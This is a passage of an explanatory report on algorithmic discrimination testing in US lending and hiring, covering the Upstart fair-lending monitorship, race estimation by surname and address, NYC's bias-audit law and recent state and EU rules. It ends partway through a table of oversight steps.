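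## Lending models and the search for a less discriminatory alternative

Upstart, a US lending platform, supplies its model to many banks, as Workday supplies its software to many employers. In 2020 it agreed to let outside experts test the model and publish much of what they found. The model approved Black applicants less often than White ones, and the experts identified an alternative that would probably have narrowed the gap. Upstart and the experts could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to adopt such an alternative.

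### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's model uses data about an applicant to predict whether the person will default or repay early, and Upstart turns the prediction into an interest rate. If that rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum, Upstart declines the applicant. The model is not a language model, and an output filter would have only a percentage to check.

The dispute began with the model's use of education data. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that applicants who had attended colleges serving minorities paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart rejected that conclusion, but it stopped grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores and began grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group had the same average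 graduate income as other colleges.

In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor, according to the firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports. Under the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) has published, the monitor had to look for less discriminatory alternatives that maintained the model's predictiveness.

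The monitor measured disparities among people who applied in the first quarter of 2021. It left out applicants no partner bank would have considered, so that the results would reflect Upstart's model and not the banks' rules. It also assumed the same loan amount and term for every applicant. To build alternative models, it used Upstart's records of past borrowers. These cover only people Upstart had approved, so nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

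### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Lenders usually don't know an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage. Upstart estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname and then adjusts for where the applicant lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / *T*,

where *T* is the sum of the same product over all races, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

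Suppose that 20% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 80% are White. The applicant's area is home to 3,000 of the country's 40 million Black residents and 1,000 of its 200 million White residents, leaving out other groups. The two products are

- Black: 0.20 × 3,000 / 40,000,000 = 0.000015
- White: 0.80 × 1,000 / 200,000,000 = 0.000004

The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 15 / 19, or 79%. The surname alone suggested 20%.

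An analyst who assigns people to a group only when the probability is at least 80% would leave this applicant out. Relman Colfax instead used a proportional method, which adds 0.79 to the count of Black applicants and 0.21 to the count of White applicants.

The formula assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live. It also relies on population figures, although loan applicants may differ from their neighbours. A surname taken at marriage can make the estimate wrong. The monitor considered the estimates too unreliable to test disparities for American Indian, Alaskan Native or multiracial applicants.

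Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give the wrong disparity. Imagine 1,000 applicants in two equal pools.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each applicant is Black | 80% | 20% |
| Black applicants | 400 | 100 |
| White applicants | 100 | 400 |
| Approved | 220 (44%) | 280 (56%) |

The proportional method estimates approval rates of 46.4% for Black applicants and 53.6% for White ones, an adverse impact ratio of 0.87. These estimates are correct if the lender approved both races at the same rate within each pool. But the approval totals for each pool would be the same if the lender had approved 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White ones in every pool, which would make the true ratio 0.67. The analyst sees only the totals, so can't tell which ratio is right. The method understates the disparity if Black applicants are approved less often than White applicants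 with similar surnames and addresses.

### Disparities in approval and price

For approvals, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio and investigated any statistically significant ratio below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's. It reasoned that an automated model is easier to adjust and retest than most hiring procedures, so smaller disparities are worth pursuing.

For prices, the monitor used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average interest rates divided by the standard deviation of the rates. If Black borrowers paid 21% on average, White borrowers paid 20% and the standard deviation was 5 percentage points, the result would be 0.2. The monitor investigated differences above 0.30.

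Only the approval ratio for Black applicants crossed either threshold. It was below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2021 and again in later data up to early 2022. Women also had lower approval rates than men, and Black, Hispanic and female applicants received somewhat higher interest rates, but these gaps were within the thresholds. Approval and price results are linked because a bank with a low maximum rate rejects applicants whom another bank would have offered an expensive loan.

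The public reports withhold the actual ratios as confidential. A reader can't tell whether Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60.

The monitor didn't adjust these figures for credit history, because doing so could hide the disparity it was looking for. Even a sound credit criterion may have an equally good substitute that excludes fewer Black applicants. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may well explain the gap, but that doesn't show that Upstart's model was the least discriminatory one available.

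The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, a variable that is useful to the model solely or largely because it correlates with race. But the monitor couldn't rule out that the model combined several variables into such a proxy.

### Training many models

The search for an alternative takes the third step of the disparate impact test, which comes from employment law, and turns it into an engineering procedure:

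1. Measure the accuracy and disparity of the current model, called the baseline.
2. Train many variants, each with a different set of variables or different training settings.
3. Plot every variant's error against its disparity.
4. Discard any variant that another one beats on both measures.
5. Among those left, choose the one with the smallest disparity whose loss of accuracy is acceptable.
6. Check the choice on data that played no part in the search.

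The applicant's race is used to compare the models but is never an input to them. Whether a lender or employer may choose a model this way has been disputed since the 2026 Justice Department opinion.

Models can be equally accurate and have different disparities because accuracy measures how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of whom they affect. Suppose 480 of 600 applicants in group A and 320 of 400 in group B would repay a loan. Two models each reject everyone who would default and 100 people who would repay.

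| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected in group A | 20 | 60 |
| Wrongly rejected in group B | 80 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rates, A and B | 77% and 60% | 70% and 70% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.78 | 1.0 |

Model X might rely on the length of a person's credit history and Model Y on rent payments. The lender has no business reason to prefer either. But it would reject 40 more creditworthy people in group A with Model Y than with Model X.

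An alternative also must not create serious problems for other groups. The monitor gave the example of a model that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor would accept this model because the ratio for women stays well above 0.90, but would reject one that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90.

### Limits of the search

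If groups repay at different rates, a model's accuracy limits how far it can reduce disparity. Suppose 80% of group A's 600 members would repay but only 60% of group B's 400. A perfect model approves exactly the people who would repay, so group B's approval rate is 0.75 times group A's. To raise that ratio to 0.90 with the fewest mistakes, a lender would have to approve 48 people in group B who would default. No model with more than 95.2% accuracy can therefore reach 0.90. A model with 85% accuracy makes 150 mistakes, which leaves much more room to reduce disparity by changing which people it gets wrong.

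Hindsight can make alternatives look too easy to find. Once the outcomes are known, anyone could improve Model X by adding a rule that approves the 80 people in group B whom it wrongly rejected. The new model would be more accurate and less discriminatory on those 1,000 applicants, but no better than Model X on the next 1,000. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas make a related argument in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). They conclude that a purely quantitative definition of an alternative has problems without new data, and that the law will need a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on the search, but find these limits weak in a formal sense, so a lender can't use them as a general excuse for not looking.

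A lender's failure to find a less discriminatory model is weak evidence that none exists, since the lender may not have looked hard. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models, which add up weighted variables. The method either finds a less discriminatory model that meets set performance requirements or certifies that there is none. The certificate covers only that type of model and the data supplied. A different type of model, or a new variable such as rent payments, might still yield a less discriminatory alternative.

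### The two alternatives to Upstart's model

The monitor's search produced many candidates, most of which were too inaccurate or no less discriminatory. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report, focuses on two, Model 2 and Model 4. It measures their accuracy with Upstart's confidential error score, where lower is better.

| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
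|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher, figure withheld | Higher, to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would gain directly from either model, while its partners would bear the forecast loss. That forecast assumes the baseline's predictions are correct for every borrower, which puts any model that disagrees with the baseline at a disadvantage. All three models predicted too many defaults among borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, but Model 4 overpredicted the least.

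Approving more people can harm those who then default. Model 2 identified future defaulters as well as the baseline did, so its higher error score seems to come from predicting early repayment less well. Early repayment costs investors interest but doesn't harm the borrower. Model 4 missed more of the people who went on to default, but it also wrongly labelled fewer reliable borrowers as likely defaulters.

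The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already replaced the baseline by the time the analysis was finished. The monitor instead asked Upstart to use the same procedure for future models.

### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart tests a model by cross-validation. It divides its borrowers into several parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The error score varies from part to part. The monitor calculated that the baseline's average score had a standard error of 10 points, and it proposed to treat any alternative that scored within 10 points of that average as good enough. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted the baseline, so it could hardly call a similar score inadequate.

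Upstart compares two models on the same parts and looks at the differences between their scores. An invented example shows how the methods can disagree.

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative error | 485 | 495 | 505 | 515 | 525 | 505 |

The baseline's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative is acceptable under the monitor's method. But the alternative does 5 points worse every time, so it is clearly less accurate under Upstart's method.

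Upstart has the better statistical argument. Its comparison removes the variation that affects both models equally, while the monitor's range partly measures how much data the lender has, so a lender with few borrowers would have a wide range and have to accept larger losses of accuracy. The monitor calculated that the range would shrink to about 5 points if it used 15 parts, as Upstart does, though it considered that range too narrow. Upstart also typically replaces a model for a gain of 1 point, which makes it hard to call a loss of 4.8 points meaningless.

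The monitor has the better practical argument. Developers tune the baseline model to score as well as possible, so an alternative will usually score at least slightly worse. If any measurable loss rules out an alternative, lenders will rarely adopt one, and testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Some other lenders accept a loss of up to 5% on their own accuracy measures.

Small losses may also disappear once a model is in use. In one experiment, the monitor trained a baseline and an alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better than the baseline on two of five parts of the later data. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the monitor had used later data, including those loans, to choose which variables to drop from the alternative.

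A better test would measure how much money a given loss of accuracy costs and how many more people are approved as a result. The public reports give estimates of the cost of Model 2 but not of the size of its benefit, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart adopted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a newer search technique, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds them back into training. Upstart planned to use this technique against disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and the monitor didn't verify how well the technique worked.

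### Earnest's settlement in Massachusetts

Upstart volunteered for its monitorship, whereas the Massachusetts Attorney General investigated the student lender Earnest. Earnest settled on July 10, 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the settlement terms and Earnest's denial of the allegations.

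The first allegation concerned the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it to score applications for student loan refinancing until September 2017. The Attorney General alleged that it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in both approval and price. An applicant with an excellent payment record could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The settlement gives no figures for the disparity.

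The second concerned a "knockout rule" that Earnest used until June 2023. The rule automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders (permanent residents), before Earnest considered whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that this risked discriminating by national origin.

Earnest also allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. It designed one model partly to reproduce earlier decisions, which had depended on variables that staff chose without firm procedures. Automating those decisions could preserve any bias in them.

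Rejected applicants would have had trouble discovering any of this. Staff chose the reasons for a rejection from a menu that at times lacked some of the education variables, so they sometimes picked another reason, and the applicant would get an ordinary-looking letter with the wrong explanation.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the Cohort Default Rate, college rankings and the knockout rule. It must test its models and rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff. It must also appoint a team to oversee its algorithms and keep an inventory of its models and their test results. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and whether the borrower later defaulted. It must send the Attorney General a compliance report, then another each year for three years.

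These records would give an analyst most of what they need for the search described above. But the required list doesn't include race, so Earnest would probably have to estimate it. The settlement also doesn't set a maximum disparity or specify how much accuracy Earnest should give up for a less discriminatory model. It has stronger enforcement than the Upstart monitorship but is vaguer about this accuracy tradeoff, which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about.

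### Federal lending and housing rules

Upstart's monitor and the Massachusetts Attorney General both relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under that law, known as Regulation B, which for decades recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". Under the official commentary, part of the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means, and the monitor drew on those words when it set its accuracy standard.

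The CFPB now takes the opposite view, that ECOA does not authorise disparate impact claims, and issued a final rule on that basis on April 22, 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), it adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on July 21, and intentional discrimination remains unlawful.

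The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit on better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one during the monitorship, with lower rates for applicants identified through their census tract, but neither the monitor nor the two advocacy groups would endorse it. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the new rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

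The CFPB can stop enforcing disparate impact, but courts decide what the statute means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the new reading. After *Loper Bright*, they need not defer to either the new reading or the old one. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that a civil rights group has brought a second lawsuit to overturn the rule.

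Disparate impact claims are more secure in housing law because the Supreme Court upheld them under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities*. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed to withdraw its regulations on how to prove these claims (HUD, 2026). The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) explains that HUD would not replace the regulations and would leave interpretation to the courts. The rule was still a proposal in late April, when *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described its likely effects. A final rule could not undo the Court's decision, but tenants and borrowers would lose a published test to rely on.

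If the courts accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, a mortgage applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. Someone refused a student loan or an ordinary personal loan usually can't, because the Act covers only loans connected with housing, and would have to rely on state law. In September 2026, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending.

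## New York City's bias audit law and later state and European rules

Earnest must test its lending models every year under its settlement with Massachusetts. New York City's Local Law 144 requires every employer that uses certain AI hiring tools to have them audited every year and to publish the results. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It was the first government to require audits of commercial hiring software. Few employers have published an audit, and the law lets them keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. Several states have since made unjustified disparities unlawful without requiring anyone to measure them.

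### Tools, auditors and penalties

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that gives a person a score, label, ranking or recommendation, if a computer helped to choose which factors count and how much. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

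The law would cover the model that screens 1,000 applicants if the employer simply accepts its decisions. It would not cover a line of ordinary code that rejects everyone with a long employment gap, even if the code produced the same selection rates, because a person chose that criterion.

The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees whom the employer is considering for promotion. It doesn't apply when software searches stored résumés for people to invite to apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. That probably excludes features such as Workday's Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters.

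An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit, but only the employer is liable if no audit is done. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's model and training data.

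An employer must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using such a tool, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree.

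A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more.

### What a published audit shows

The city's rules include a sample audit of a résumé-screening tool. These are the audit's results for five of the seven racial and ethnic groups. The city calls the adverse impact ratio the "impact ratio."

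| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

An audit must also give ratios for men and women and for every combination of sex and race. In the sample, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more advanced, the ratio would rise to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such unstable figures but can leave the smallest groups out of every audit. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability, so an audit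 could not support or refute the age claim against Workday.

A second sample concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on an audit. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published results as evidence of a disparate impact. Local Law 144 also doesn't require the auditor to check whether "culture fit" predicts job performance, or whether another measure would produce a smaller disparity.

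### How an audit can miss a disparity

For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer invites far fewer than half of the applicants. If a model ranks 1,000 applicants by score, for example, the audit compares the share of each group that ranks in the top 500.

| | Group A (600) | Group B (400) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
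| Among the top 500, as the audit counts | 312 (52%) | 188 (47%) | 0.90 |
| Among the top 340, whom the employer invites | 240 (40%) | 100 (25%) | 0.625 |

The employer would correctly publish a ratio of 0.90 for a tool with a ratio of 0.625 in use.

Missing demographic data are another problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of these audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The law requires auditors to report the number of these applicants and leave them out of the ratios.

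Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for a group when some applicants' group is unknown. If *s* of the group's *n* known members advanced and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants don't state their group, and the model advances 200 of 500 known members of group A and 140 of 400 in group B. The published ratio is 35 / 40 = 0.875. If all 100 belong to group B, its true rate could be between 28% and 48%, and the ratio between 0.70 and 1.20.

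By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The city doesn't let auditors estimate missing race data from names and addresses, the method Upstart's monitor used. This avoids the errors of such estimates but leaves many audits incomplete.

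Employers can also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, even if those employers hire for different jobs. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute some of its own data, but a new user doesn't have to. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. Pooling can also hide disparities. Suppose a tool advances 50% of group A and 30% of group B for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If equal numbers from each group apply for each kind of job, the combined rates are both 40% and the ratio is 1.0, although the tool's rates fail the four-fifths rule for both kinds of job.

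Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one vendor had screened for 1,700 positions. The researchers found disparities that the overall figures hid. In the separate results for each position, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one position where the tool's selection rate for their group failed the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced them at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have moved forward. Positions with few applicants can fail the rule by chance, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the difference between the combined and separate results.

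If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. Some of the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores would give every group about the same rate, so we can learn nothing about the tool from such an audit.

Even with these weaknesses, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only 9 such ratios among 386. The gap between these figures is smaller than it looks, because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios, and an audit usually contains many. But employers choose whether to publish, so neither figure describes hiring tools in general.

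### How employers stay outside the law

In late 2023, 155 students working on a study by Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

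An employer that hasn't published an audit may be breaking the law, or it may use no automated hiring tool, or only one that the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The definition makes it easy for an employer to stay outside the law. An employer that gives the model's score 40% of the weight, years of experience 40% and an interview 20% needs no audit, because the score doesn't outweigh experience. A competitor using the same model needs one if it gives the score 50% and experience 30%. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers fall outside the law if human managers play the predominant role.

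That advice is harder to apply when a model sorts applicants before anyone reads their files. If recruiters see only the 340 people the model advanced, the employer has relied on the model alone to reject the other 660, whatever weight the recruiters give the score later. But applicants would need records of which files the recruiters opened to prove this, and they don't have them.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. An audit with a ratio of 0.625 would give rejected applicants much of the evidence they need for the first step of a disparate impact claim, while the first fine for not posting an audit is at most $500. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why.

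### Enforcement by the city

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the right agency.

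Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI, conducts bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The agency had received very few complaints. Enforcement that depends on complaints can't work well here, even if the helpline does, because applicants who never learn that a model was involved won't know to complain.

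The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, use the city's technology experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, so employers that publish nothing may still go undetected.

Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the city agency that enforces the law in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning the law firm sent to clients in November, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders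 a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither the agency's expansion nor the study changes the definition that lets employers avoid an audit.

### States that prohibit the disparity

New Jersey's rules apply the three-step approach of disparate impact law directly to automated tools. They took effect on December 15, 2025, according to the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) explains that they largely write down what the state's courts already required and that they also cover areas other than employment.

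Once applicants show a disparity, an employer needs empirical evidence that its practice is necessary, according to National Law Review. To defend the gap rule, it would need data linking long gaps to worse job performance, which the Justice Department's 2026 reading of federal law would not require. Under state guidance from March 2026, employers are also responsible for tools they buy from vendors (Boudjalis, 2026, *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*).

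California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, also prohibit unjustified disparate impact. They don't require an employer to test its tools, but a court may consider whether it did, how good and recent the tests were, and how it responded to the results. An employer would therefore be in a weak position if it found the 0.625 ratio and ignored it, or if it never tested. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years. These records could let applicants calculate selection rates, if the employer also recorded each applicant's group. By July 2026, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described an increasingly complex set of obligations for employers there.

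Illinois has prohibited AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026. The law specifically bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). It also requires employers to tell employees when they use AI in these decisions, but in June the state postponed the rules on how to give this notice. Under Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, employers must give a more detailed notice and cannot cite their use of an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim. As in California, evidence of testing can count in such a case.

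### Colorado's repeal

Colorado went further than any of these states in 2024, then scaled its law back before it took effect. The original Colorado AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' effects. The state first delayed the Act from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and on April 27 a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

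On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI law. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the required impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarizes the remaining requirements as mainly notice, record-keeping and human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

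EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removes many important testing requirements. This is a serious loss for disparate impact, since human review of single decisions can't replace testing. The new law does strengthen one kind of responsibility, by voiding contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these systems (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor in Workday's position could not use its contract to make an employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

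| Place | Start | Must employers measure results by group? | Does the rule itself prohibit unjustified disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Yes, for covered tools | No |
| California | October 2025 | No, but testing counts as evidence | Yes |
| New Jersey | December 2025 | No | Yes |
| Illinois | January 2026 | No | It prohibits discriminatory effects |
| Colorado | January 2027 | No | No |
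| Connecticut | October 2027 | No, but testing counts as evidence | No, existing law applies |

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Trump administration wants to replace differing state AI laws with a single, lighter national policy. In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to drop the proposal. In December the president used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states' broadband funding.

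The order singled out Colorado's original Act and argued that it could force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require developers to alter truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

This argument makes most sense for predictions. Suppose a lender's model correctly estimates that 80% of group A and 60% of group B will repay. A law requiring the same estimate for both groups would make the model's estimates less accurate. But Colorado's Act covered only *unlawful* differences, and disparate impact law generally allows a practice that an employer or lender can justify. A decision to reject someone also isn't a factual statement. An employer that stops penalising employment gaps has changed its criteria without making its model's output false.

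State officials of both parties have resisted federal intervention. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to block state AI laws, arguing that states must be able to protect residents from new harms. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order can't override state legislation. He was right that the order alone can't, since that takes an act of Congress or a ruling that a state law conflicts with federal law, but the order can still influence legislators. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's efforts among the concerns about overregulation that led to Colorado's repeal.

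### Indirect discrimination and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU directives apply this test to employment and, for race and sex, to many goods and services.

Once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must justify the rule. It can't easily show that the rule is necessary if a less harmful one would work as well. The gap rule would probably fail if a short skills test could identify people whose knowledge was out of date. In the United States, the applicants would have to prove that such an alternative exists. European claimants can use selection rates as evidence, but EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

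The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes most systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's credit as high-risk. Their developers must check the training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, then take steps to prevent and correct them. Under strict safeguards, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this. That could help with the missing information that weakens New York's audits. The systems must also keep logs, and deployers must monitor how the systems work.

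These checks could find a model that marks down women's résumés, but they are less likely to find a harmful criterion that an employer later adds to its prompt. The Act also doesn't require employers to publish selection rates.

In May 2026, EU bodies agreed to delay parts of the Act, moving the start of the duties for hiring and credit systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, rejected applicants can still sue for indirect discrimination, but they may have to do so without the logs that the Act will require.

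## What oversight of aggregate decisions would require

Logs like those the AI Act will require are not enough for oversight, because someone also has to match them with applicants' groups, compare the results and act on them. Legislators already favour this general approach. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a Harvard Law Review survey of 75 federal and state bills from 2022 to 2024, found that the most common way of addressing AI bias was to test, audit or adjust a system's outputs. It also noted that such rules give unclear guidance on how to implement them.

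A workable scheme would have eight steps. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) recommends most of them for hiring systems that combine several companies' products. The table divides the work between the employer and its suppliers.

| Step | Employer (the deployer) | Vendor or model developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tools | Finds every tool that affects decisions about people | States what each tool is for |
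| 2. Log the decisions | Keeps files, settings, overrides and outcomes | Records scores and model versions |
| 3. Obtain group data | Asks applicants on a separate form | Doesn't need individual answers |
| 4. Set the comparison pool | Defines who was qualified for each job | Identifies which applicants its tool scored |
| 5. Measure | Compares selection rates | Combines results from many employers |
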